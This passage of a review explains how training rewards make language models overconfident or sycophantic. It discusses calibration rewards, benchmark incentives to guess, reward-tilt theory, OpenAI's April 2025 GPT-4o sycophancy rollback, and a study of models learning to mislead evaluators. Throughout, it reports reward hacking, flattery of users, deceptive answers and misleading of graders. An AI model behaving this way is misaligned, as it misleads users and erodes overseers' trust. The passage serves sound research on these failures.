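
The correctness-trained model had usable information about its own errors. The average probability it gave to the words of its answer predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, while its stated confidence did no better than chance. RLCR added an incentive to use such information in the confidence ratings, and lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. After the maths training, the RLCR model likewise had an ECE of 10 points on maths, compared with 26 for the correctness-trained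 model, and their accuracies were 72.7% and 72.9% respectively.

Most of this gain came from the reward. Without the written analysis of uncertainty, the RLCR model still had an ECE of only 9 points on HotpotQA, compared with 34 for the correctness-trained model with the analysis. But the improvement only partly transferred to unfamiliar tasks, where the error was still large at 21 points. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that could not all be true.

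### The logarithmic score

The Brier score is one of several proper scoring rules, which are formulas that give the best expected score to an honest probability. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, used another, the logarithmic score. The reward is log(q) for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one. With natural logarithms, a wrong answer costs 0.69 at 50% confidence, 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. The Brier penalty never exceeds 1, so the logarithmic score is much harsher on near-certainty. (In practice Bani-Harouni and colleagues cap the penalty, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, and rescale the rewards.)

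This reward gives no credit for being right, so a model can get the maximum every time by answering nonsense and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, and its accuracy fell to zero. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoided the problem by generating the answer first and holding it fixed, so that training adjusted only the words that state the confidence.

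Adding a reward of 1 for correctness, as RLCR does, would not fully fix the logarithmic version. An answer with a 20% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.2 − 0.50 = −0.30 at honest confidence, which is worse than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. The same is true of any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues tested this version on a toy task, predicting the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model learned to give an invalid answer at zero confidence nearly every time, while the Brier version got 34.4% right with an ECE of 2 points. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic version did not learn to do this and was only slightly worse than RLCR, so the flaw doesn't always matter in practice.

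The logarithmic score worked well when answers were held fixed. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on trivia questions, asking it to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. Before training, it rated most answers 8 or higher. Training reduced the ECE from 34.6 points to 2.3 and raised the AUC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. In the same test, the preference-based fixes PPO-M and PPO-C had ECEs of 33 and 36 points.

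On other material, the ECE fell from 45 points to 11 for medical exam questions but rose from 28 to 29 for common-sense questions. The AUC improved for both. The experiment shows that a reward can correct overconfidence, but not where the overconfidence came from. The starting model was a finished chat model, so it could have become overconfident at any earlier stage of training, including training for approval.

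### Exams with no credit for "I don't know"

Most tests of language models share the flaw in the correctness reward. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this flaw to explain hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state as fact. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI. Their argument covers both pretraining and what follows it.

A language model can make factual errors before it is trained with any rewards. A base model learns to imitate text, and some facts in that text follow no pattern. For example, a stranger's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that the rate at which a base model generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it would misclassify statements as valid or invalid, less some correction terms. They also derive a simpler estimate for facts without a pattern.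 If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid such errors by always answering "I don't know", but then it would no longer match the text it learned from.

The proof assumes that the probabilities a base model assigns to pieces of text are roughly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's probabilities for options A to D matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning. The 53 points measured for Qwen2.5-7B do not necessarily contradict the assumption, because Damani and colleagues measured stated confidence, and a model with well-calibrated probabilities can still write "100%" every time.

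The second part is about why later training doesn't remove the errors. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. When a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than no answer. A developer who selects models by such scores will therefore favour those that guess.

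Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. The average score for an answer with probability p of being right is then:

average score = p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p exceeds t. At a target of 75%, the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain, while one that is 80% sure would gain 0.2. Kalai and colleagues call such tests "open rubric" evaluations in the version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They propose converting existing benchmarks to this format because leaderboards seldom include separate hallucination tests.

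*OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a response to the preprint in The Algorithmic Bridge, objected that the idea was not new. Kalai and colleagues themselves write that others had already noticed the problem with right-or-wrong grading. A more serious gap is that, although guessing certainly maximises a test score, the preprint includes no experiment in which changing the tests changed the models. The link between tests and training is more direct in RLVR, where the reward is the test score.

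Damani and colleagues ran an experiment close to the missing one, training a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, its ECE was 31 points, compared with 37 under the plain correctness reward. On other tasks, it was 35, compared with 46. Credit for abstaining lowered ECE, but far less than RLCR did. The researchers told the model not to abstain during evaluation, so these figures measure its confidence when it had to answer, not whether it had learned when to abstain.

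Kalai and colleagues' proof concerns whether a model answers at all, rather than how confidently it words the answer. A grader that checks only for the right city gives "I think it's Canberra" the same mark as "It's certainly Canberra", so these tests reward guessing but not words like "certainly". In the same preprint, they credit RLHF with reducing some hallucinations, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which counts against blaming confident falsehoods on training for approval alone.

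### Confidence matched to consistency

A reward can also tie a model's stated confidence to its consistency across repeated samples. If a model answers "Canberra" in seven of ten samples, its stated confidence in that answer should be about 70%. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) mainly rewarded this match in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, with smaller terms for accuracy, ordinary calibration and following the required format.

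The metacognitive part is a second question to the model: how well do its confidence scores match its consistency? Liu and colleagues compare its prediction with the measured result, on a scale from 0 to 1, and compute:

Z = 1 − (predicted match − measured match)²

The algorithm samples several replies to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When a reply beats the average on matching confidence to consistency, Liu and colleagues multiply that part of its advantage by 1 + Z. This multiplier is 2 for a perfect prediction and 1.91 for one that is off by 0.3, so the accuracy of the self-assessment changes it only modestly.

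Liu and colleagues measured the match on a scale where 1 is perfect and averaged it over ten datasets. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 0.60 to 0.77 with the same rewards but no multiplier, and to 0.84 with the multiplier. Qwen3-8B started at 0.54 and scored 0.51 without the multiplier and 0.83 with it. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, both with a prompt designed to help them. The multiplier helped, but it nearly doubles the weight of good replies even when the self-assessment is poor, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from self-assessment.

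A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, added hedges only afterwards, rewriting each answer with phrases that fit the confidence scores. The match between wording and consistency was 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. The amount of hedging in such a system depends on the scores and the rewriting instructions, and a developer can change it without retraining the first model.

A model's stated confidence can match its consistency even when its answer is wrong. If a model wrongly names Sydney in all ten samples, "I'm certain it's Sydney" matches its consistency perfectly. The accuracy and calibration terms in the reward discourage such confident errors during training, but the headline score does not penalise them.

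### Overconfidence as evidence of training to please

An overconfident answer is therefore weak evidence that developers trained a model to please people. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence was already near certainty after pretraining alone, and training with a reward that contained no human preference raised it further. The evidence is stronger for stated confidence than for wording, because Damani and Bani-Harouni collected numerical ratings and did not count hedges or strengtheners. Extending the conclusion to wording relies on the inference that a model has no incentive to learn when to hedge if hedging doesn't increase its reward.

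These findings don't rule out approval training as a cause of overconfidence. Commercial assistants typically go through both approval training and training that rewards correct answers, and a reward model that gives hedged answers lower scores could add to overconfidence left by pretraining or correctness rewards. The experiments also used open models of at most 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

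None of the four projects reports a test of sycophancy among its main results. Their questions come from standard benchmarks, which rarely include a user's opinion for the model to agree with. Damani's three versions of Qwen2.5-7B would suit such a test well. An experimenter could add "I think it's Sydney" to the question about Australia, add similar wrong suggestions to other questions, and count how often each version adopts the user's mistake. If overconfidence and sycophancy have separate causes, RLCR should lower stated confidence in wrong answers but agree with users' mistakes about as often as correctness training does.

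Rewarding only correct answers might even reduce sycophancy while increasing overconfidence. If the training questions included users' false beliefs, agreeing with those beliefs would earn a reward of 0, even if the user would have liked the answer. The model would learn to contradict users when they were wrong, but the reward would not discourage it from claiming 100% confidence each time.

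## How preference training strengthens agreement with the user

Unlike overconfidence, sycophancy requires a user who holds an opinion. The usual explanation is that raters favour replies that share that opinion. Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (October 2023). Most of them worked at Anthropic, so they could examine the reward model behind Claude 2 as well as human preference data.

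"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" first measured sycophancy in five assistants (Claude 1.3, Claude 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2). The assistants commented more favourably on an argument when the user said "I really like the argument", and more harshly when the user disliked it, which the paper calls feedback sycophancy. Answer sycophancy means adopting a user's suggestion. When users proposed a wrong answer and added that they were "really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%. To test mimicry sycophancy, a user credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, such as a John Donne poem to Sylvia Plath. The assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could name the right poet when asked. Another test challenged the assistants' correct answers to see whether they would give way. All five assistants had been trained with human feedback, so these results alone can't show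 what human feedback contributed.

### Features that predict which reply people choose

To find out what raters reward, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of replies from hh-rlhf, an Anthropic dataset in which crowd workers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or better written. Each comparison gave +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0. They then fitted this model, where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve that turns a score difference into a probability:

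probability that people pick A over B = σ(sum of weight × comparison, over all features)

Each weight estimates how much one feature adds to a reply's score when the two replies match on all the others. Using a short list of readable features, the model predicted 71.3% of choices it had not seen, nearly as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (roughly 72%).

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences had the largest effect of any feature on the probability that a reply was chosen, at about six percentage points. A reply that matched the user's views, and was otherwise equal, would therefore win about 56% of the time, which corresponds to a score lead of only 0.24. Under the RLHF formula with β at 0.25, even this small lead raises a behaviour from 30% of answers to 53%.

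The agreement feature is broader than sycophancy. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed better with whatever the user had stated or implied, including true beliefs and reasonable wishes. If a user asks for dinner ideas and mentions being vegetarian, a reply that suggests meatless dishes matches the user's preferences without being sycophantic. The regression therefore shows that raters liked agreement, but not how far this extends to agreement with mistakes. Truthful replies also had an advantage, though a smaller one.

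### Authority tone beside agreement

One of the 23 features was "authoritative", so the analysis measured how well tone, as well as agreement, predicted preferences. In the chart of results, it came second, just behind matching the user's beliefs and ahead of empathy, relevance and truthfulness. Sharma and colleagues repeated the analysis six times, leaving out a different sixth of the data each time, and then again with single features removed. Agreement was always among the strongest predictors, but in some of these repeats an authoritative tone was stronger.

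The study's method also gave agreement an advantage over authority tone. The estimate for agreement combines two features, agreement with what the user said outright and with what the user implied, because the data were not sufficient to separate their effects reliably. The estimate for authority tone covers only one feature. On this evidence, raters in the early 2020s rewarded an assured manner about as much as agreement.

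The instructions given to GPT-4 described authoritative replies as confident, commanding or forceful, and perhaps short on nuance. A plain statement can fit that description as well as "I'm certain" does, so the result is compatible with the earlier finding that annotators penalised hedges and gave strengtheners no bonus. Unlike those earlier counts, this regression includes truthfulness as a separate feature, but how well it separates truth from tone depends on the accuracy of GPT-4's labels. If GPT-4 missed errors that the raters noticed, or took an assured reply for a true one, the regression would attribute some of the effect of truth to tone, or the reverse. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites earlier work finding that people also judge assertive replies to be more factual than they are.

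Chen and colleagues reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said what they wanted from an assistant and then rated 29,347 replies. The ratings correlated with length, formatting and the language of refusals, none of which people had been asked about, at least as strongly as with text measures of the qualities they had been asked about. Sharma's 23 features include concision but not length itself, so if authoritative replies in hh-rlhf tended to be longer, some of the apparent preference for an authoritative tone may have been a preference for length.

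Raters' preference for an assured manner is more specific than a general liking for pleasant replies. Politeness and optimism were near the bottom of Sharma's chart, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found almost no correlation between people's choices and either positive sentiment (0.017) or markers of politeness (−0.007).

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, describes authoritative tone as an easily learned trait that reliably won approval in RLHF, and classes sycophancy among exploits of the same superficial kind. Sharma's regression supports this classification better than the survey does.

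Because the regression adds up the weights, it can't show whether raters like an assured tone equally in replies that agree with them and replies that contradict them. They might enjoy "You're right, it's Sydney" and resent "No, it's Canberra", as the hypothesis about softened disagreement requires. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (2025), an analysis of more than 7,500 conversations, reports a related pattern. Users who thought that AI should reflect their values gave lower ratings to replies with reasoning and nuance than other users did. The same people may therefore want agreement and dislike nuance, although nuance is not the same as hedging and the study did not vary either one experimentally.

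Language models that act as judges may introduce a preference that people don't share. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found a feature that contrasts concrete structure and measurable processes with flexibility or "embracing uncertainty". Replies on the concrete side won more often with three model judges and less often with people. Training on the model judges' choices could make an assistant sound more definite than its users would like.

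### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

To test this more directly, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 gave each one of being true. They prepared three replies to each misconception: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that supported the false belief. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because a reward model had selected each one from 4,096 attempts.

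Claude 2's reward model scored sycophantic replies to misconceptions above corrections without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections with an explanation highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply above the explained correction 45% of the time. Crowd workers, five for each pair of replies, also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder.

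The 95% figure, from the comparison with bare corrections, is more striking but harder to interpret. One of those corrections reads "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me." It contradicts the user, but it is also short, unexplained and hedged. The sycophantic reply about the sun is long, detailed and confidently worded. A reward model that gave no weight to agreement could produce much the same result if it scored explanations higher or hedges lower. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer, and in it the truthful reply usually scored higher than the sycophantic one.

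The crowd workers most likely picked the false reply because they failed to see that it was false. They had no internet access, and a liking for being agreed with would not explain their choices, since they were not the users who held the misconceptions. Raters can reward sycophancy because they enjoy agreement or because they can't spot an error, and only better-informed raters would correct the second problem.

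Sharma and colleagues then measured how well Claude 2's reward model filters out falsehoods. They had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the reply that the reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, that reply was sycophantic about 75% of the time. If a truthful reply had always been picked when there was one, the figure would have been about 25%. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model scored a false reply above an available truthful one.

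### Which forms of sycophancy rose during training

If the reward favours sycophancy, training a model to maximise it should increase sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that feedback sycophancy and mimicry sycophancy rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, but they report no such rise in answer sycophancy. When they repeated the measurement on an older Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters, using a different reward model, feedback and answer sycophancy rose, while mimicry showed no clear trend.

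Only feedback sycophancy rose in both runs. It concerns judgements of quality, such as whether a poem is good, where a rater has no correct answer to check against and can easily mistake flattery for a fair assessment. Agreeing with a user that Australia's capital is Sydney rather than Canberra is a riskier way to please, because raters who know the answer will mark it down.

Sharma and colleagues also tried a simpler kind of optimisation called best-of-N, which generates N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 reduced both answer and mimicry sycophancy. The same reward model reduced both further when the researchers inserted a request for truthful answers at the start of each conversation. Evidently, the reward model could distinguish many sycophantic answers from honest ones,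 but the difference affected its scores less without the request.

All three forms of sycophancy were present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining and instruction tuning must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues therefore conclude only that human preferences are one of several causes. Their results also don't explain why the same reward model reduced mimicry in one procedure while mimicry rose in another.

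### Reward tilt

Shapira and colleagues supply a general condition that helps with this question. Take a prompt in which the user is wrong, and divide the starting model's possible answers into those that agree and those that correct. RLHF multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(reward / β). Let M(agree) be the average of this multiplier over the agreeing answers, M(correct) its average over the corrections, and p the share of answers that agree before training. Their first theorem then gives:

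change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (M(agree) − M(correct)) / average multiplier over all answers

Agreement rises exactly when M(agree) is larger, meaning that agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-reward answers. The factor p × (1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, when the model is equally likely to agree or disagree.

The multipliers depend on β, so Shapira and colleagues also use a simpler quantity, the reward tilt, which is the average reward of agreeing answers minus the average reward of corrections. Their second theorem shows that a positive tilt raises agreement if training is light enough.

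The tilt and the multipliers can give different results. Suppose a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. The starting model agrees in 30% of its answers, corrects the user without an explanation in 65%, and corrects the user with an explanation in 5%. Let agreement score 0.5, a correction without an explanation 0, and a correction with an explanation 1, which is roughly how Claude 2's reward model ranked such replies. Corrections then average 0.07, so the tilt is +0.43. The outcome depends on how hard the developer trains (a smaller β means harder training).

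| β | M(agree) | M(correct) | Agreement after training | Penalty that keeps agreement at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.12 | 39% | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.46 | 44% | 0.31 |
| 0.25 | 7.39 | 4.83 | 40% | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 148 | 1,574 | 4% | none |

Agreement rises at first because most corrections are bare and score low. With harder training, the few explained corrections come to dominate, and the model ends up less sycophantic than it started, even though the tilt was positive throughout. Best-of-N follows the same pattern. Keeping the best of four answers raises agreement to 64%, while keeping the best of 64 lowers it to 4%, because a batch of 64 nearly always contains an explained correction.

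This may partly explain Sharma's mixed results. The direction of the change depends on the reward model, which answers the starting model can already produce, and how strongly the procedure optimizes for reward. Claude 1.3 may have produced enough high-scoring corrections for best-of-N to select one. Nobody has checked this for those models, and the two procedures also used different prompts.

### From raters' choices to a tilted reward

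Tilt has to come from the comparisons on which developers train the reward model. Shapira and colleagues show that only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction matter for its direction. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule and the reward model learns them perfectly, the tilt equals the average log-odds with which raters pick the agreeing answer. (The log-odds of a probability P are log(P / (1 − P)), so 50% gives 0.)

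Because this is an average of log-odds, the tilt can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. Predicting the effect of light training therefore requires knowing how strong raters' preferences are, as well as how often they favour agreement. If the reward model fits the raters' choices imperfectly, the tilt can also differ in sign from the raters' average, unless their bias is large compared with the model's error.

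Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement because people who rate replies to their own prompts may share the mistakes in those prompts, and so mark down corrections as errors. If so, preference data should be more sycophantic when the prompt's writer rates the replies than when a stranger does, though their paper does not test this. Sharma's crowd workers were strangers to the user and still chose some sycophantic replies, so using strangers as raters would probably reduce the bias without removing it.

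### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

The same mathematics yields a repair. Shapira and colleagues look for the trained model that stays as close as possible to the ordinary RLHF result while agreeing with the user's mistake no more often than the starting model did. Their sixth theorem proves that there is exactly one such model, and that developers would obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the notation used here:

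penalty = β × log(M(agree) / M(correct)), or zero if this is negative

At β = 0.5 in the example, the penalty is 0.5 × log(2.72 / 1.46), or 0.31, which keeps agreement at 30%. The penalty does not change the relative shares of the corrections, so training still usefully raises explained corrections from 5% of all answers to 25%. Without the penalty, they rise to 20%.

The repair is designed only to prevent an increase in sycophancy, so it does not remove what the model already had from earlier training, here 30% of answers. It also requires a detector of agreement during training, on prompts where the developer knows that the user is wrong. Agreement is often implicit, and a model optimised against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single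 penalty for all prompts on which the user is mistaken. They did not train a model with either version, though they cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N.

### Does tilt predict the change in behaviour?

To see how common tilt is, Shapira and colleagues used Sharma's test questions, with user messages such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure" and "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but roughly 30–40% of prompts had a positive tilt, with similar proportions for all three reward models.

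They next split the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts with a positive tilt and fell on prompts with a negative tilt. Best-of-N selects by reward, so some link between reward and outcome is guaranteed. The result is still informative because the tilt, measured on answers that one model wrote on instruction, predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall in another model's spontaneous answers.

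The evidence from actual reinforcement learning is weaker. A version of the same Llama 3 trained with PPO was more sycophantic across the whole prompt set than the instruction-tuned version, as the general explanation predicts. But it was a ready-made public model, so the comparison doesn't show that the tilts Shapira and colleagues measured caused the difference. They found a positive tilt on only a minority of prompts, which would not obviously lead to an overall rise. It could if the model was more undecided on those prompts, or if the reward used in its training differed from the ones they measured.

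Also, not all of the prompts contain a clear mistake by the user. In one, the question is "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggests blue, so agreeing is hardly a factual error.

A more important problem is that the instruction to support the user told the model not to acknowledge that the user might be wrong, which in effect told it not to hedge. The instruction to be accurate had no such clause. Shapira and colleagues note that reward models may favor assertiveness or "reduced hedging" for its own sake, so part of the measured preference for agreement may reflect style. They also did not control for differences in length or sentiment between the two sets of answers. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of agreement from that of confident wording, and neither can Sharma's comparison of long sycophantic replies with bare corrections. A cleaner test would use the four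 replies about Sydney and Canberra, which vary the city and the hedge independently.

### The same theorem applied to hedging

Shapira and colleagues apply their first theorem only to agreement, but it holds for any trait, including the absence of hedges. RLHF makes unhedged answers more common exactly when they have a larger average multiplier than hedged ones. The existing evidence on hedges doesn't establish whether unhedged answers do.

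The averages in the theorem are taken over answers that the starting model would give, but the OpenAssistant reward model's low scores for hedges came from ready-made openings. To measure those averages, an experimenter would need to sample answers from an instruction-tuned model, sort them by wording and compare their rewards. If a model already leaves out hedges in 95% of its answers, training can raise that share by at most five percentage points, however strongly the reward penalizes doubt.

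Unhedged answers are right more often, so a reward for correctness can look like a reward for confident wording. To show that the reward favours the wording itself, an experimenter would need pairs of answers that differ only in hedging. Agreement with a false belief does not raise this problem, because a reward for correctness would discourage it.

The repair is harder to apply to overconfident phrasing because leaving out a hedge is a fault only when the model has reason for doubt, whereas agreeing with a false statement is always a fault under Shapira's definition. Penalising every unhedged answer would teach a model to write "I think" before facts it knows well. The natural alternative is to penalise answers that are both wrong and unhedged, but the theorem can then fail to capture the bias at all.

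Suppose a starting model is right half the time and gives 70% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones without a hedge. Let the reward be 1 for a right answer plus 0.5 for leaving out hedges, with β at 0.5. After training, wrong, unhedged answers fall from 15% to about 5% of all answers because accuracy has risen. The penalty formula gives zero. But the share of wrong answers without a hedge rises from 30% to 54%, so a user who gets a wrong answer is less likely to see a warning.

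## Training for approval in the GPT-4o update and in a study of misled evaluators

Even if a reward favours an assured manner, a model may have acquired that manner in some other way. It may have picked it up in pretraining, or it may sound surer after training because it is right more often. Authority tone means an assured, expert-sounding manner, considered apart from whether the answer is right. To call it a symptom of reward optimisation, we need to know three things:

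1. The tone becomes more common when developers train the model on the reward.
2. Adding the tone alone, with the rest of the answer unchanged, raises the reward.
3. The tone becomes more common without a matching gain in accuracy.

If the first condition isn't met, the tone may have existed before the reward was applied. The second excludes a tone that spreads only because it tends to accompany something else the reward favours, such as agreement. The third excludes a model that sounds surer because it has become more accurate. The third condition is less strict than a definition of reward hacking that Wang and colleagues cite, which requires performance on the real objective to fall.

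Overall totals can mislead about the third condition. In the earlier example of a reward for correctness with a bonus for leaving out hedges, training raised the share of unhedged answers from 50% to 84% and accuracy from 50% to 91%. The share of wrong answers without a hedge also rose, but the totals obscure this because tone seems to have kept pace with accuracy. A better test compares tone on questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training.

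### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began withdrawing the update four days later. It explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

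The first post describes the update as overly flattering or agreeable. The second adds that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the replies. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable replies.

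A new signal can increase flattery even if the combined reward still penalises it. Suppose a starting model flatters the user in 30% of its replies and β is 0.25. The primary signal scores flattery 0.5 below other replies, while the click signal scores it 0.5 above them. If developers train on the primary signal alone, flattery falls to 5%. If clicks make up a quarter of the reward, the combined reward still scores flattery 0.25 below other replies, but flattery falls only to 14%. The version trained with clicks would flatter users more than twice as often as the version trained without them.

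OpenAI did not publish the weight it gave each signal or a comparison in which it removed only the clicks, so the clicks' contribution is unknown. The first post describes clicks as a routine part of how OpenAI shapes its models, so the update may have given them a larger role rather than introduced them. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

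### What OpenAI's tests found before release

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which used fixed sets of prompts to test the model's maths, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about a change in its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and it said in its second post that this was the wrong decision.

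The A/B test was a poor check on this update. One of its standard metrics is the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If training produced replies that get more thumbs-up clicks, the test results should look good whether those replies were better or only more flattering. A click also records a reaction to a single reply, not what the person thinks of the assistant after a week. OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

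Neither post documents a change in how confidently the model phrased its answers. They describe flattery, agreement and emotional validation, but give no hedge counts, confidence ratings or calibration figures. The testers' concern about tone and style might have included a more assured manner, but OpenAI does not explain what had changed. Sycophantic replies can be hedged, so the reported flattery does not show whether the model also sounded more confident.

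OpenAI promised to treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some updates before release. In its first post, OpenAI had already said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback. None of these commitments specifically concerns hedging or calibration, though evaluations of hallucination and reliability could cover them.

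### What later system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on safety testing published with the model, describes training directly against sycophancy. OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, then used the score as a reward signal. This practical method resembles the penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues derived.

On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests of the fast version, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users than with the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to lower a similar score on similar conversations, so it may have learned to avoid only the forms of sycophancy that the scoring method detects.

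In a separate part of the card, on deception, OpenAI writes that models may learn to be overconfident or to trick fallible graders, even when their internal reasoning indicates uncertainty, because success earns a high reward. This is close to the proposal that overconfident phrasing comes from reward optimisation, but OpenAI offers it as a possibility and does not test it. The evaluations in that part mostly count false or unsupported claims. In one, testers asked about images they had removed, and OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o3 gave deceptive answers 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI had rewarded the new model for admitting when it could not complete a task.

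The card's results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, suggest that a model's willingness to answer can change without its knowledge changing much. The small reasoning model o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, leaving about 1% unanswered. Its GPT-5 successor got 22% right and 26% wrong, leaving about 52% unanswered. If the two models hedged their answers equally often, this is a major reduction in confident errors, but the card does not report how often either model hedged.

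Later system cards extend the work on emotional effects. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (October 2025) compares how versions of ChatGPT's default model respond to people in distress, and OpenAI also added an evaluation of emotional reliance. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for emotional reliance among users under 18. It also reports that Astra is less likely to add excessive or judgmental caveats to replies on sensitive topics. Such caveats warn about the topic rather than express doubt about an answer, so this result doesn't measure hedging.

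### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

The OpenAI posts include no figures for how training changed accuracy or people's ability to notice errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two small models from 2023 and 2024 with about 7 billion parameters each.

In one task, reading comprehension, each question was about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had one right and one wrong option. The model, a version of Llama 2, chose an option and argued for it. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models: a task-specific one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments, and a general one based on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies from two models.

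The second task was programming. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for it, so they based the reward on how people test programs. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program. The reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two easiest of the about 34 benchmark tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. The correlation between this reward and human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgements.

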